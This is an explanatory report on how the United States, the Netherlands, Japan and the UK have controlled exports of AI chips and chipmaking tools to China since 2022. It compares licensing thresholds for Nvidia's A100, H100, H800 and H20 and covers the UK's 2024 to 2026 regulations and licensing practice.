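# The UK and US semiconductor export controls on China

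## What did the United States restrict from 2022, and how did the Netherlands and Japan follow?

Semiconductor export controls are laws that restrict the sale abroad of computer chips, the machines that make them, and the related software and know-how. Since October 2022, the United States has used these controls to keep China from buying the chips used to train advanced artificial intelligence and from making equivalents at home. The Netherlands and Japan, where the leading chip toolmakers outside the United States are based, introduced their own controls in 2023. The United Kingdom took no part in the arrangement between those three governments, but it added advanced chips and some chipmaking tools to its own control lists from April 2024.

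### Licences, lists and the limits of Wassenaar

An export licence is official permission for a particular sale abroad. Most exports don't need one. When a government wants to monitor a class of goods, it puts them on a control list, which defines each item by technical thresholds, such as a speed, wavelength or temperature. Anyone exporting an item that meets the thresholds must first apply for a licence and tell officials who the buyer is and how the buyer will use it. Many listed items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Officials can approve every application for a listed item or refuse every one, so the list alone doesn't show whether sales are banned in practice.

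An end-use control depends on what the goods will be used for. Even if the goods are ordinary and appear on no list, the exporter needs a licence if they know, or the government has told them, that the goods will go into a missile programme, for example. The United States also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions to which exporters may not send American goods without a licence.

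Most US allies take their control lists from international agreements. The main one for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which 42 states agree common lists of arms and dual-use items. It was poorly suited to the controls Washington wanted. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston explain in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that a new entry needs every member's consent, can usually be added only once a year, and can take three years even in good conditions. Russia is a member and can therefore block additions. The founding document also rules out measures directed against any particular state. A government that wanted to stop the newest AI chips from reaching China therefore had to write its own rule.

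### The American rules, 2022 to 2024

The United States issued semiconductor export controls on China on 7 October 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Department of Commerce that writes and enforces controls on dual-use exports.

A chip needed a licence for China if it met two thresholds. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. A chip doing 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 300 trillion 16-bit operations, meets the second threshold exactly. BIS later named this product total processing performance, or TPP. The transfer rate mattered because developers train large AI models on many linked chips, so a fast chip with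 slow links is less useful to them. BIS set a presumption of denial for most licence applications, which means officials refuse them unless the exporter gives a reason to approve.

BIS listed only eleven kinds of chipmaking tool, all of them deposition equipment, which lays down very thin films of cobalt, tungsten and other materials on a wafer. The heavier restriction was an end-use control, which required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, listed or not, if the exporter knew it would go to a factory in China making advanced chips. CSIS gives the thresholds as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below, and NAND storage with 128 layers or more. BIS was more lenient towards factories in China whose owners had headquarters in the United States or a friendly country, and judged those applications case by case.

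BIS also required US citizens and companies to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, even if every machine and part involved was foreign and outside US law. It relied on an existing power to control support for weapons of mass destruction, which it now interpreted as covering advanced chipmaking. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, written soon after the rule, counted at least 43 senior executives of Chinese chip companies who were US citizens and might have to choose between their jobs and their US citizenship.

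The foreign direct product rule applies US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Without it, the chip control would have had almost no effect, because most of the factories that make the most advanced chips are in Asia. Under the 2022 version, a chip made in Taiwan and bound for China is subject to US law if either the chip or the major equipment of the plant that made it is the direct product of specified American technology or software. BIS applied the same reasoning to goods for Chinese supercomputers and for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

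The two-part chip test had a hole in it. A designer could keep all of a chip's arithmetic and escape the control by slowing its connections. Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, went on supplying Chinese customers with slightly weaker models, among them the H800, on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published in October of that year, BIS conceded that such chips offered nearly comparable capability for training AI. It dropped the transfer-rate test. Under the new text a chip falls in the top tier in either of two ways:

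- its TPP is 4,800 or more; or
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more.

The density figure is meant to stop buyers from avoiding the controls by buying three small chips in place of one big one. For example, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 hits the limit if it measures about 270 square millimetres or less. BIS put weaker data-centre chips in a second tier, which exporters could ship under a licence exception after giving notice and waiting 25 days for objections. Because Chinese companies had been buying through foreign subsidiaries, BIS also extended the licence requirement to other countries under a US arms embargo or on US lists of national security and missile concerns. A companion rule issued the same day added more chipmaking tools to the controls.

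In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened controls on foreign-made chipmaking tools. It had found that Chinese factories of concern were still buying such tools, many of them containing American technology or chips made with it. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two more foreign direct product rules. One covered specified tools bound for China and other embargoed destinations, and the other covered a wider range of tools bound for named companies on the Entity List. BIS told exporters to treat even one chip inside a machine as a warning sign that the second rule might apply, reasoning that nearly every chip factory in the world uses some American equipment. The package also covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors depend on. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Commerce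 Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), counted 24 newly controlled types of equipment, three types of software and 140 additions to the Entity List.

BIS largely exempted exports from a list of countries that it considered able to control the key tools themselves, and for the first of the two rules it also exempted countries with equivalent controls. South Korea was not exempted at first. CSIS reads this as an incentive for South Korea to bring its law into line, which seems right. The American approach had moved far since 2022, and by the end of 2024 allies could either adopt their own controls or be subject to American ones.

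### Why Washington needed allies

The United States was in a much weaker position in 2022 because it makes many, but not all, of the tools a chip factory needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. ASM International, also Dutch, and Tokyo Electron in Japan make other equipment that advanced factories need. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, warns that these companies could redesign their machines without American technology, so that the foreign direct product rule would no longer apply, and then sell them to China.

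China was already not buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The first Trump administration had pressed the Dutch government to block a sale, and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had none. China could still buy older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, along with deposition and other equipment, and its engineers were getting more out of the older machines than many people had expected. CSIS mentions SMIC's announcement that it was producing 7-nanometre chips without EUV, which was unverified when CSIS wrote.

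BIS acted first and alone, after inconclusive talks with allies earlier in 2022. One US official acknowledged that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us." Companies warned that Chinese buyers would take their orders elsewhere.

By the end of January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan had reached an understanding with the United States to restrict some of their own chipmaking tools. The three governments published no text, and CSIS still calls it a "reported" deal. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce official, gave the best early account of its limits to a Senate committee in February 2023. He said the Dutch and Japanese governments would not restrict what their own citizens did for Chinese chip factories, set up anything like the Entity List, or control goods for Chinese companies trying to build chipmaking tools, leaving only a control list in each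 country.

### Two lists that do not name China

The Netherlands and Japan both announced their plans in March 2023. Japan acted first, requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July 2023 under its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act.

The Dutch measure took effect on 1 September 2023. *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch official gazette, forbids the export of listed equipment without a licence from the trade minister. "Export" means shipment out of the European Union, so a sale to Germany needs no licence, but a sale to China, the United States or Britain does. The list covers certain lithography machines, three kinds of deposition equipment, pellicles (the thin protective films used in EUV machines) and the equipment that makes them, plus related software and technology.

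The lithography entry singles out one company's products by technical specifications alone. It covers machines that use light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, as well as machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less. Feature size is calculated as 0.25 times the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture of the lens, so a machine using 193-nanometre light needs an aperture of at least about 1.07 to meet the 45-nanometre threshold. A lens working in air cannot exceed 1, so in practice this means immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer. These machines must also be able to align one layer on another to within 1.50 nanometres, which limits the group to the better models. The Dutch government expected about 24 licence applications at the outset and 20 a year after that.

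The Dutch measure does not mention China. The government called it "country neutral", according to AP's *Dutch semiconductor machine export restrictions to come into force in September*, and justified it by the military uses of advanced chips and the Netherlands' exceptional place in the industry. A CSIS survey of allies' laws, including Japan's, found no China-wide controls on advanced chips, apart from a partial exception in Taiwan. EU rules let a member state add its own controls on grounds of public security or human rights, so the Dutch minister did not need to name an adversary. The government also had a reason not to name China, whose ambassador in The Hague had already warned that his country "won't just swallow this". The UK's controls are also country-agnostic, meaning that they apply to all destinations and name none, so their form alone does not set British policy apart from that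 of the two governments that did join Washington. Any difference must lie in what each government lists and whom it licenses.

Dutch and Japanese licensing policies were milder than those of BIS, at least as stated. CSIS cites a Reuters report that Japan would not presume that license applications should be denied. When the Netherlands widened its control list in 2024, the government stressed that it would judge applications case by case and that the rules were "not an export ban", as Export Compliance Daily reported in *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact* (2024).

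The gap between the Dutch and Japanese announcements in March 2023 and the start dates in July and September also gave Chinese factories time to stock up. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, against $2.9 billion in the same two months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to Financial Times figures that CSIS quotes. A longer-lasting weakness is that neither country has an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so a company can in principle move production abroad and ship from there. Japanese firms did this after Japan tightened licensing of certain chemicals for South Korea in 2019, making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea.

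The Netherlands has since expanded its list. The Government of the Netherlands announced in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that the list would cover more DUV machines from 7 September 2024. The Jordan Times reported that these were ASML's 1970i and 1980i models, older immersion machines with less precise alignment. ASML called the change technical and expected no effect on its finances. In January 2025 the trade minister widened the licence requirement again with *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), published in the Staatscourant.

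The European Commission added many of the Dutch items to the EU's common control list with effect from 15 November 2025, and the Dutch government rewrote its own list to match in *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), published in the Staatscourant. The better immersion machines, the pellicles and some of the deposition equipment moved to the EU list, so every member state must now require a licence to export them. The Netherlands kept the rest as national controls: the older immersion machines, equipment that raises their output by as little as one per cent, several more deposition and cleaning tools, and instruments that look for defects or measure alignment on finished layers. The Dutch controls had begun a little over two years earlier with a Dutch minister acting alone. Britain, having left the EU, had to decide for itself whether to match the EU controls.

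### Where the UK fits

Britain's semiconductor industry is strongest in chip design, where Arm in Cambridge licenses processor designs to companies around the world; in compound semiconductors, which use materials such as gallium arsenide instead of silicon; and in some etching and deposition equipment. Unlike the Netherlands and Japan, Britain has no equipment maker comparable to ASML or Tokyo Electron.

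Britain was probably absent from the 2023 understanding because it had no comparable chokepoint, meaning a product that China needed and could get almost nowhere else. CSIS's list of countries that control key chokepoints in the AI chip supply chain offers decent support for this, since it names the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, but not the UK. British chip designs are a possible exception, but the US did not need Britain's help to restrict them, because a British-designed AI chip still has to be made in a factory, and if that factory runs on American equipment, the 2022 US rule already covers the finished chip. Britain's etching and deposition tools are a closer call, since both the American and Dutch lists include deposition equipment, but a niche supplier could hardly have made up for the loss of the American machines.

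A chokepoint cannot have been enough, because Germany, South Korea and Taiwan are also on the CSIS list but were not party to the understanding. The Netherlands and Japan made complete machines that an advanced Chinese factory could buy where American ones did not exist or were forbidden. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, later described the general worry as China buying the same goods from Japan, Korea or the Europeans.

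There is less evidence for the rival explanation, that Britain was unwilling. In November 2022 the British government ordered a Chinese-owned Dutch company to undo its takeover of Britain's largest chip factory, as *The United States Announces Export Controls* records. This is weak evidence about export policy, because blocking a purchase at home doesn't lose British toolmakers any sales. But it does suggest that the government already regarded Chinese access to chip technology as a security matter. The chokepoint account fits the known facts best if it is amended to refer to substitute machines, but it remains an inference because the three governments have never published the terms of their understanding.

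## What has the UK itself put under control since 2022?

Britain first controlled AI chips in April 2024, eighteen months after BIS did, in a package that burdened quantum computing firms most. The government rewrote those controls in December 2025 and drew up another round for December 2026. Britain keeps its dual-use controls in two lists, which cover different parts of the country.

### Two lists and a border

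The Export Control Act 2002 gives ministers the power to control exports of goods that could have a "relevant consequence". According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), that phrase includes harm to the national security of the UK or of any friendly state, so ministers can restrict an export that would endanger only an ally.

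One of the two lists, Schedule 3 of the Export Control Order 2008, covers dual-use items that Britain controls by its own decision, under numbers beginning with PL. The other is Annex I of the assimilated Dual-Use Regulation, a 2009 EU regulation that Britain kept as domestic law after leaving the EU. Until 2025 it mainly covered items that Britain had agreed to control in Wassenaar and in similar forums for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological goods.

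The 2008 order applies throughout the UK, but the assimilated regulation applies only in Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows the EU's current list under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on its trade. Firms throughout the UK therefore have to check Schedule 3, along with the British Annex I if they are in Great Britain or the EU list if they are in Northern Ireland.

### The controls of April 2024

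Ministers signed the UK government's *Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* on 7 March 2024, and they took effect on 1 April. The regulations added three entries to Schedule 3: PL9013 for electronics, PL9014 for computers and PL9015 for materials processing. Under each, export of the listed goods, software or technology is "prohibited to any destination", but in practice an exporter may ship with a licence from the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU). The requirement is the same for exports to China and the United States, and it also covers technical files sent by email.

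PL9013 covers two kinds of dry etching machine, which use gas or plasma to remove material from a wafer. The first etches in all directions and removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times as readily as silicon. The second etches in one direction and combines pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements.

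Another part of the entry helps explain the 100-to-1 figure. It controls the technology for making gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers use in their most advanced processes and in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. To build one, a manufacturer stacks thin layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etches away the silicon-germanium to leave the silicon sheets suspended. A less selective etch would damage the sheets. The control includes "process recipes", the settings for each production step, but excludes know-how for maintaining tools. It also excludes process design kits, which matters to Britain's chip designers because these are the files a chip factory gives customers so that they can design chips for its production lines.

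PL9013 covers scanning electron microscopes of a kind that engineers use to recover a chip's design from a finished chip. To meet the definition, a microscope must, among other things, position its stage to better than 30 nanometres, store images of more than 200 million pixels and run at more than 21 kilovolts. The regulations exempt microscopes built to accept a chip factory's standard wafer carriers, so ordinary inspection machines are not controlled. The regulations also control software that aligns images of a chip's successive layers and turns them into a circuit layout.

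PL9013 also covers masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography that Annex I did not already list. Masks are the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip. The entry does not cover lithography machines or deposition equipment, the two main groups of tools on the Dutch list of 2023. Annex I already had a section from Wassenaar on chipmaking equipment, so the new entry filled gaps in an existing control.

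Much of the rest concerns quantum computing. PL9013 lists chips that work at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero or colder, the refrigerators that keep them that cold, amplifiers that add very little noise, and silicon and germanium of unusual isotopic purity. PL9014 lists quantum computers. A machine with 34 to 99 working qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, needs a licence only if its two-qubit operations fail at most once in 10,000 times. This error threshold rises with the number of qubits, and a machine with 2,000 or more needs a licence whatever its error rate. PL9015 adds certain metal 3D printers and the technology for some high-temperature coatings.

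In a short explanation, the department wrote that Britain had committed to the new controls "along with a number of other like-minded countries", which it did not name. It held no consultation, citing the seriousness of the threat and the lack of any other policy that would achieve the same result. It also did not prepare a full impact assessment. It expected a noticeable effect on only a small number of companies, chiefly in the quantum sector.

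Officials described a serious threat and a negligible cost to business in the same document, which could both be true if British firms sell very little of what the entries cover. That is easy to believe of AI chips, since Britain has no large factory making them, and the department doesn't mention chips when it describes the burden. The reference to like-minded countries also fits the problem with Wassenaar, where Russia can block any addition. The department put changes agreed in the established forums into Annex I and the new technologies into Schedule 3, which suggests that a smaller group of governments had agreed on a common list outside Wassenaar and that each was writing it into national law.

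### Four Nvidia chips under three tests

Under the UK's 2024 regulations, a chip needs a licence if it can exchange data with chips other than volatile memory at 600 gigabytes per second or more and has a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000. In the regulations' example, a chip with two processors, each doing 200 trillion 16-bit operations a second, has a TPP of 2 × 200 × 16, or 6,400, which is above the TPP threshold.

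If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest TPP. The exporter must also use the chip's ordinary "dense" speed, even if the maker advertises a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros. Nvidia rates its A100, released in 2020, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 624 trillion with sparsity. The dense figure gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The sparse figure would have given 9,984 and put the A100 well inside the British control.

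The same calculation for the H100, at about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The H800 has the same arithmetic performance, but Nvidia cut its main chip-to-chip link from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second for the Chinese market. Adding its connection to the host computer still leaves the total below 600 gigabytes per second. The H20, a later model for China, reportedly performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, but keeps the 900-gigabyte-per-second link.

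| Chip | TPP | Main link, GB/s | US test of 2022 | US top tier of 2023 | UK test of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence | No licence |

The A100 meets both American tests, which start at 4,800, but falls about 17 per cent short of the British threshold. The H800's TPP is more than two and a half times that threshold, and only its slower link keeps it outside the British control. BIS dropped the transfer-rate condition in October 2023 because of chips like this, but the text British ministers signed five months later still included it.

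The department gave no reason for either number. One guess is that the like-minded countries negotiated their text before BIS revised its own, and that the British wording comes from the earlier American test. That would not explain the higher figure of 6,000.

The H20 is also outside the American top tier. Its die of about 814 square millimetres gives it a performance density of roughly 2.9, far below the 5.92 that would put a chip of its speed in that tier. It is just below the second tier, which starts at a TPP of 2,400 for a chip of that density. Nvidia evidently designed it to stay under these thresholds. BIS responded in April 2025 with a separate licence requirement for H20 sales to China.

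Britain measures each chip separately. PL9014 extends the control to any computer containing a listed chip, but the A100 is not listed. A server with eight A100s is therefore not covered by that rule, even though their combined TPP is nearly 40,000. Britain's 2024 test also has no equivalent of performance density. These gaps are large on paper but matter less in practice, because American law can still apply to an Nvidia chip after it reaches Britain.

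In other ways the British definition is broad. It covers graphics processors, tensor processors, programmable logic devices and custom chips, as well as analogue and photonic designs that hardly anyone sells yet. An analogue unit has no bit length in the usual sense, so the exporter multiplies its trillions of operations per second by a fixed 8.

### BIS follows on quantum and transistor technology

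Britain controlled most of the other items in the 2024 package before the United States did. BIS issued its controls on 6 September 2024, five months after the British ones took effect. The US controls covered quantum computers and their cryogenic parts, electron microscopes for recovering chip designs, technology for gate-all-around transistors, and metal 3D printers, a list very close to the contents of PL9013 to PL9015.

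With these controls BIS created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. It lets American exporters ship the newly listed quantum, materials and chipmaking items without individual licences to countries that BIS judges to have equivalent controls. BIS decides eligibility country by country and item by item, and it included Britain among the eligible countries. The exception does not cover AI chips, which BIS controls under separate entries with different thresholds, so Britain's TPP test of 6,000 does not make those chips eligible.

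The order of events suggests that Britain did not simply copy the United States. It controlled AI chips a year and a half after the United States did, using a weaker test, but it acted first on quantum computers and gate-all-around technology. BIS then rewarded governments that had done the same. The near-identical lists are strong evidence that the governments had agreed on the items beforehand, but they don't show who proposed them.

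### December 2025: the lists move closer to Europe's

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the update that took over many of the Dutch controls, gave the EU its own version of these entries from 15 November 2025. The Commission normally updates its list each year to match what the international forums have agreed. *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes this update as the first to go beyond those agreements. The extra items have numbers in the 500s. In 3B501, for example, 3 stands for electronics, B stands for test, inspection and production equipment, and 501 marks an item outside the forums' agreed lists.

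British ministers laid matching regulations two days later, and these came into force on 16 December 2025. *NTE 2025/30* (2025), a UK government notice to exporters, announced that the government was deleting PL9013, PL9014 and PL9015 and adding new 500-series entries to the assimilated Dual-Use Regulation. The stated aim was to align Great Britain with Northern Ireland and simplify compliance for firms across the UK.

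The move avoided overlapping controls in Northern Ireland, where the new EU list applied alongside Schedule 3, which covers both Northern Ireland and Great Britain. Had ministers left the PL entries where they were, a Belfast company selling an etching machine would have had to check it against a British entry and an EU entry, with different numbers and possibly different wording. Ministers instead moved the controls to a regulation that applies only in Great Britain, so Northern Ireland uses the EU text and Great Britain uses the equivalent British entries.

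The change also lengthened the list of tools. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission revises dual use list* (2025) names the EU's chipmaking entries. Some, such as dry etching equipment, EUV masks, electron microscopes and cryogenic wafer probes, correspond to items Britain had controlled since 2024. Others are EUV lithography machines, deposition equipment and pellicles, none of which appeared in PL9013. *EU and UK update their respective dual use export control lists*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, confirms that Britain added controls on electronics, chipmaking equipment and special materials to match the EU.

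Part of the 2023 Dutch list thus entered British law through the EU. The deposition entry could cost British firms more than the lithography one, because they make some deposition equipment but no EUV machines.

It is less clear what happened to the test for AI chips. *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (University of Liège, 2025) describes the EU's entry as covering advanced computing circuits "such as field programmable logic devices". Customers can reconfigure these chips after purchase, and most AI models are not trained on them. If the EU entry covered nothing else and Britain copied it exactly, graphics processors like the H100 would have dropped off the British list in December 2025.

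Such a quiet removal seems unlikely. The 2024 British entry also named programmable logic devices as examples, alongside graphics processors, so the Liège wording may mention only one of several examples. Officials said their change replaced the old controls, and they announced no relaxation for chips. Still, the phrase leaves some doubt about whether the thresholds of 600 gigabytes per second and 6,000 carried over unchanged.

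### The regulations of 2026

In October 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced another revision. The government laid the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2026 before Parliament on 3 November, to take effect on 1 December. An updated version of the notice, which the compliance blog Mr. Sanctions reproduced as *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), said that date was subject to parliamentary procedure. The 2024 regulations went through under the negative procedure, under which regulations become law unless either House votes to annul them. Annulments are extremely rare, so if ministers used the same procedure again, the new controls very probably took effect on 1 December.

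Officials said some of the changes reflect what Wassenaar and the other forums agreed in 2025, while others update the controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials as part of Britain's "wider international commitments". That wording is close to the language of 2024 and again suggests an agreement among a smaller group of governments. The notice gives no thresholds for chips or tools.

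The EU's revision of the same autumn is the best guide to the likely content. It took effect on 20 November 2026. The software company AEB, in *Check your material master* (2026), reports additions to the chipmaking entry 3B501 for:

- deposition of molybdenum and ruthenium, two metals used in chip wiring;
- EUV lithography and EUV masks; and
- the cleaning of single wafers.

AEB also reports a longer list of integrated circuits under 3A501. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) adds that these include advanced computing chips with one or more digital processing units. The British entry of 2024 used almost the same phrase for the processors in its chip test. The EU may therefore have adopted in 2026 a test like the one Britain introduced two and a half years earlier, or it may have revised a version it already had.

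Britain has good reason to match the EU additions. The government argued in 2025 that firms in Great Britain and Northern Ireland should face the same controls, and the additions already bind Northern Ireland. The British notice covers the same fields, and the dates are less than two weeks apart. But the match is an inference, and it doesn't establish the thresholds that determine whether a particular chip needs a licence.

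Which of the four Nvidia chips now need a British licence depends on whether the 2024 thresholds survived both revisions. If they did, the H100 still needs a licence and the A100, H800 and H20 do not. If the government has since removed the transfer-rate condition, as BIS did, the H800 needs one too. The A100 would need one only if the government also lowered the TPP threshold below 5,000 or added a density test.

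### The two systems side by side

US controls are stricter on chips and cover more chipmaking tools, but British controls apply to more countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, when BIS added chipmaking tools in November 2023, it required licences for exports to China, Macau and 21 other places under a US arms embargo. The British entries apply to all destinations, including allies, though general licences ease the requirements for many of them.

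| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | From October 2022; since 2023, TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92 | From April 2024; TPP of 6,000 and a transfer rate of 600 GB/s in the 2024 text |
| Etching tools, microscopes and EUV masks | Added in several rounds from 2023 | From April 2024 |
| Deposition tools | From October 2022, with later additions | Further types from December 2025, matching the EU |
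| Gate-all-around technology | From September 2024 | From April 2024 |
| Quantum computers | From September 2024 | From April 2024 |
| Destinations for chip and tool controls | China and other specified countries, depending on the item | Every destination |

A lower threshold does not always mean a stricter outcome. In January 2026, BIS adopted case-by-case review for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (BIS, 2026). It gave Nvidia's H200 as an example, and all four chips in the comparison above also fall below both limits. American law still requires a licence to send an A100 to China, but officials no longer presume they should refuse it.

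## Is the British approach country-agnostic in practice, and how much has US pressure shaped it?

BIS tells exporters in advance how it will treat an application to sell a given chip to China, whereas British officials prefer to judge each case separately. Kate Joseph, a senior official at the trade department, explained why to the Business and Trade Committee on 30 June 2026, speaking about trade and investment with China in general (*Oral evidence*, 2026). She thought individual decisions made more sense than broad rulings on which sectors are safe, because the economic benefit and the security risk differ each time.

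The text of the British chip entries is country-agnostic, but ministers do not appear to have used that term for export controls. Sir Chris Bryant, as trade minister, came closest at the same hearing when he said, "It is not just China; this is country agnostic," but he was talking about governments that fail to declare industrial subsidies to the World Trade Organization. Whether the controls are also country-agnostic in practice depends on how Britain licenses exports.

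### Hostile states without names

Ministers first set out a position on chips in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *National semiconductor strategy* (2023), published on 19 May, two months after the Dutch and Japanese announcements. They proposed using export controls and investment screening to stop "hostile actors" from building technology that could harm national security. The executive summary does not name any. They also promised to work with business on how export controls might expand to cover semiconductors.

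Ten months later they signed the first chip controls without a consultation. On 18 April 2024, less than three weeks after the controls took effect, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, announced a consultation on export controls for emerging technologies in a speech on economic security, according to techUK's *Deputy Prime Minister delivers speech on Economic Security at Chatham House* (2024). Dowden spoke of "hostile states", while The Next Web's *UK mulls fresh controls on ‘sensitive tech’ after China cyber attack claim* presented the plan as new curbs on China.

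The Labour government that took office in July 2024 was more direct about China, though not about chips. In June 2025 it gave the Commons a summary of its "China audit", a review of the UK's whole relationship with China. The summary repeated the defence review's description of China as a "sophisticated and persistent challenge" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Most of the audit stayed classified. A year later, Bryant told MPs that China posed a significant risk to British interests in some areas, and that the government would not necessarily want to publicise which ones.

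### How licensing treats China

British export law does name China in one place, the military end-use control, which covers unlisted goods meant for military use in certain destinations. The government announced on 8 December 2021 that it would add China to those destinations (Parallel Parliament, 2021), and did so in 2022 by amending the Export Control Order 2008, the same order that later included the first chip entries. The change tightened controls on exports to China, as WorldECR's *UK overhauls export control licensing regime* (2021) reported.

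Nvidia's A100 and H800 fell outside the British chip test of 2024, so an exporter could send either to most countries without a British licence. The military end-use control could still apply if the exporter knew, or officials had warned it, that the buyer was a Chinese weapons laboratory, but it would not apply if the laboratory were French.

For goods that need a licence, officials apply the same eight Strategic Export Licensing Criteria to every country. Criterion 5 concerns Britain's national security, and criterion 7 concerns diversion, the risk that goods will end up with someone other than the declared buyer. Bryant told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee on Economic Security, Arms and Export Controls on 15 July 2026 that officials must find a clear risk before refusing a licence under the first four criteria, but have more latitude under criteria 5, 7 and 8 (*Oral evidence*, 2026).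 Justin Madders, a Labour member, pointed out that officials had used criterion 7 for more than 400 refusals, far more than any other criterion.

None of this wording singles out China. But a company selling advanced chips to a Chinese buyer will find criteria 5 and 7 harder to meet than one selling to a Norwegian buyer, and the drafters surely expected that.

The government distinguishes between countries more openly in its general licences. An open general export licence (OGEL) lets a registered exporter ship specified goods to specified countries without applying each time. General licences cover exports of the newly listed items to allies but not to China. In June 2026 the government extended its general licensing for dual-use goods to South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and Britain's overseas territories. It already covered EU members, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand,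 Japan, Norway and Switzerland. Bryant expected the extension to save about 500 individual applications.

Richard Foord, a Liberal Democrat, asked what the new countries had promised in return. Bryant mentioned no promises. He said the government had chosen the countries based on its past licensing decisions and had checked the choice with the foreign and defence ministries. Countries whose applications British officials had usually approved got a general licence. This is a sensible way to run a licensing office, but it also turns case-by-case judgements about countries into a formal list.

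The government also introduced another end-use control in 2026. Bryant described it only briefly, as a way to cover goods outside the existing categories where the government has "higher risk concerns".

One weakness of the British approach is that Britain does not check where goods are after they arrive. Foord asked for a pilot scheme, but Bryant was unenthusiastic. He said that the United States checks less than 1 per cent of shipments at a cost of about $2.25 million a year, that Germany makes seven or eight checks a year, and that he would rather spend the money on vetting buyers beforehand. His argument is reasonable for a helicopter part that a known customer orders every year, but less convincing for AI chips, which are small, expensive and easy to resell, and which Chinese companies have already bought through subsidiaries in other countries. How much this matters depends on whether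 the wider general licence covers the most advanced chips. Rosemary Pratt, the official in charge of export controls, said it has "very specific exclusions" in some cases, but did not list them.

People also carry technology abroad. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, told the same hearing that the risk often lies in what people know, and mentioned the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which requires some foreign students and researchers to get clearance to work on sensitive subjects at British universities. The scheme exempts citizens of the EU, the United States and several other friendly countries, but not Chinese citizens.

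The number of chip and tool licences that officials have granted and refused for China would be a better test than any of these rules. Ministers gave the July hearing figures for other countries. They said 395 licences for Israel were in force, 192 of them non-military, and that officials refused 29 standard individual licences for the United Arab Emirates between 2021 and 2025. They gave no figures for China. None of the 69 questions was about China, and only one was about AI. Members spent most of the session on arms for Israel and the war in Sudan.

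Even a count of licences would not show how much was shipped, because many licences state only the maximum an exporter may send. Bryant promised data on actual exports, beginning with the first quarter of 2027. For now, there is good evidence that Britain treats China differently from how it treats its allies, but very little on how often it refuses licences for exports to Chinese buyers.

### Arm and Alibaba

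In the best-known British case, a company made the decision itself. On 14 December 2022, the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell some of its most advanced processor designs to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Arm had concluded that neither the United States nor Britain would approve a licence for its Neoverse V designs, according to Reuters' *U.S., UK export controls hit China's access to Arm's chip designs* (2022), which relayed the report. It was the first known time Arm had decided it could not export its best designs to China. Arm told the Chinese news site TMTPost only that it must follow export controls wherever it operates (Sun, 2022).

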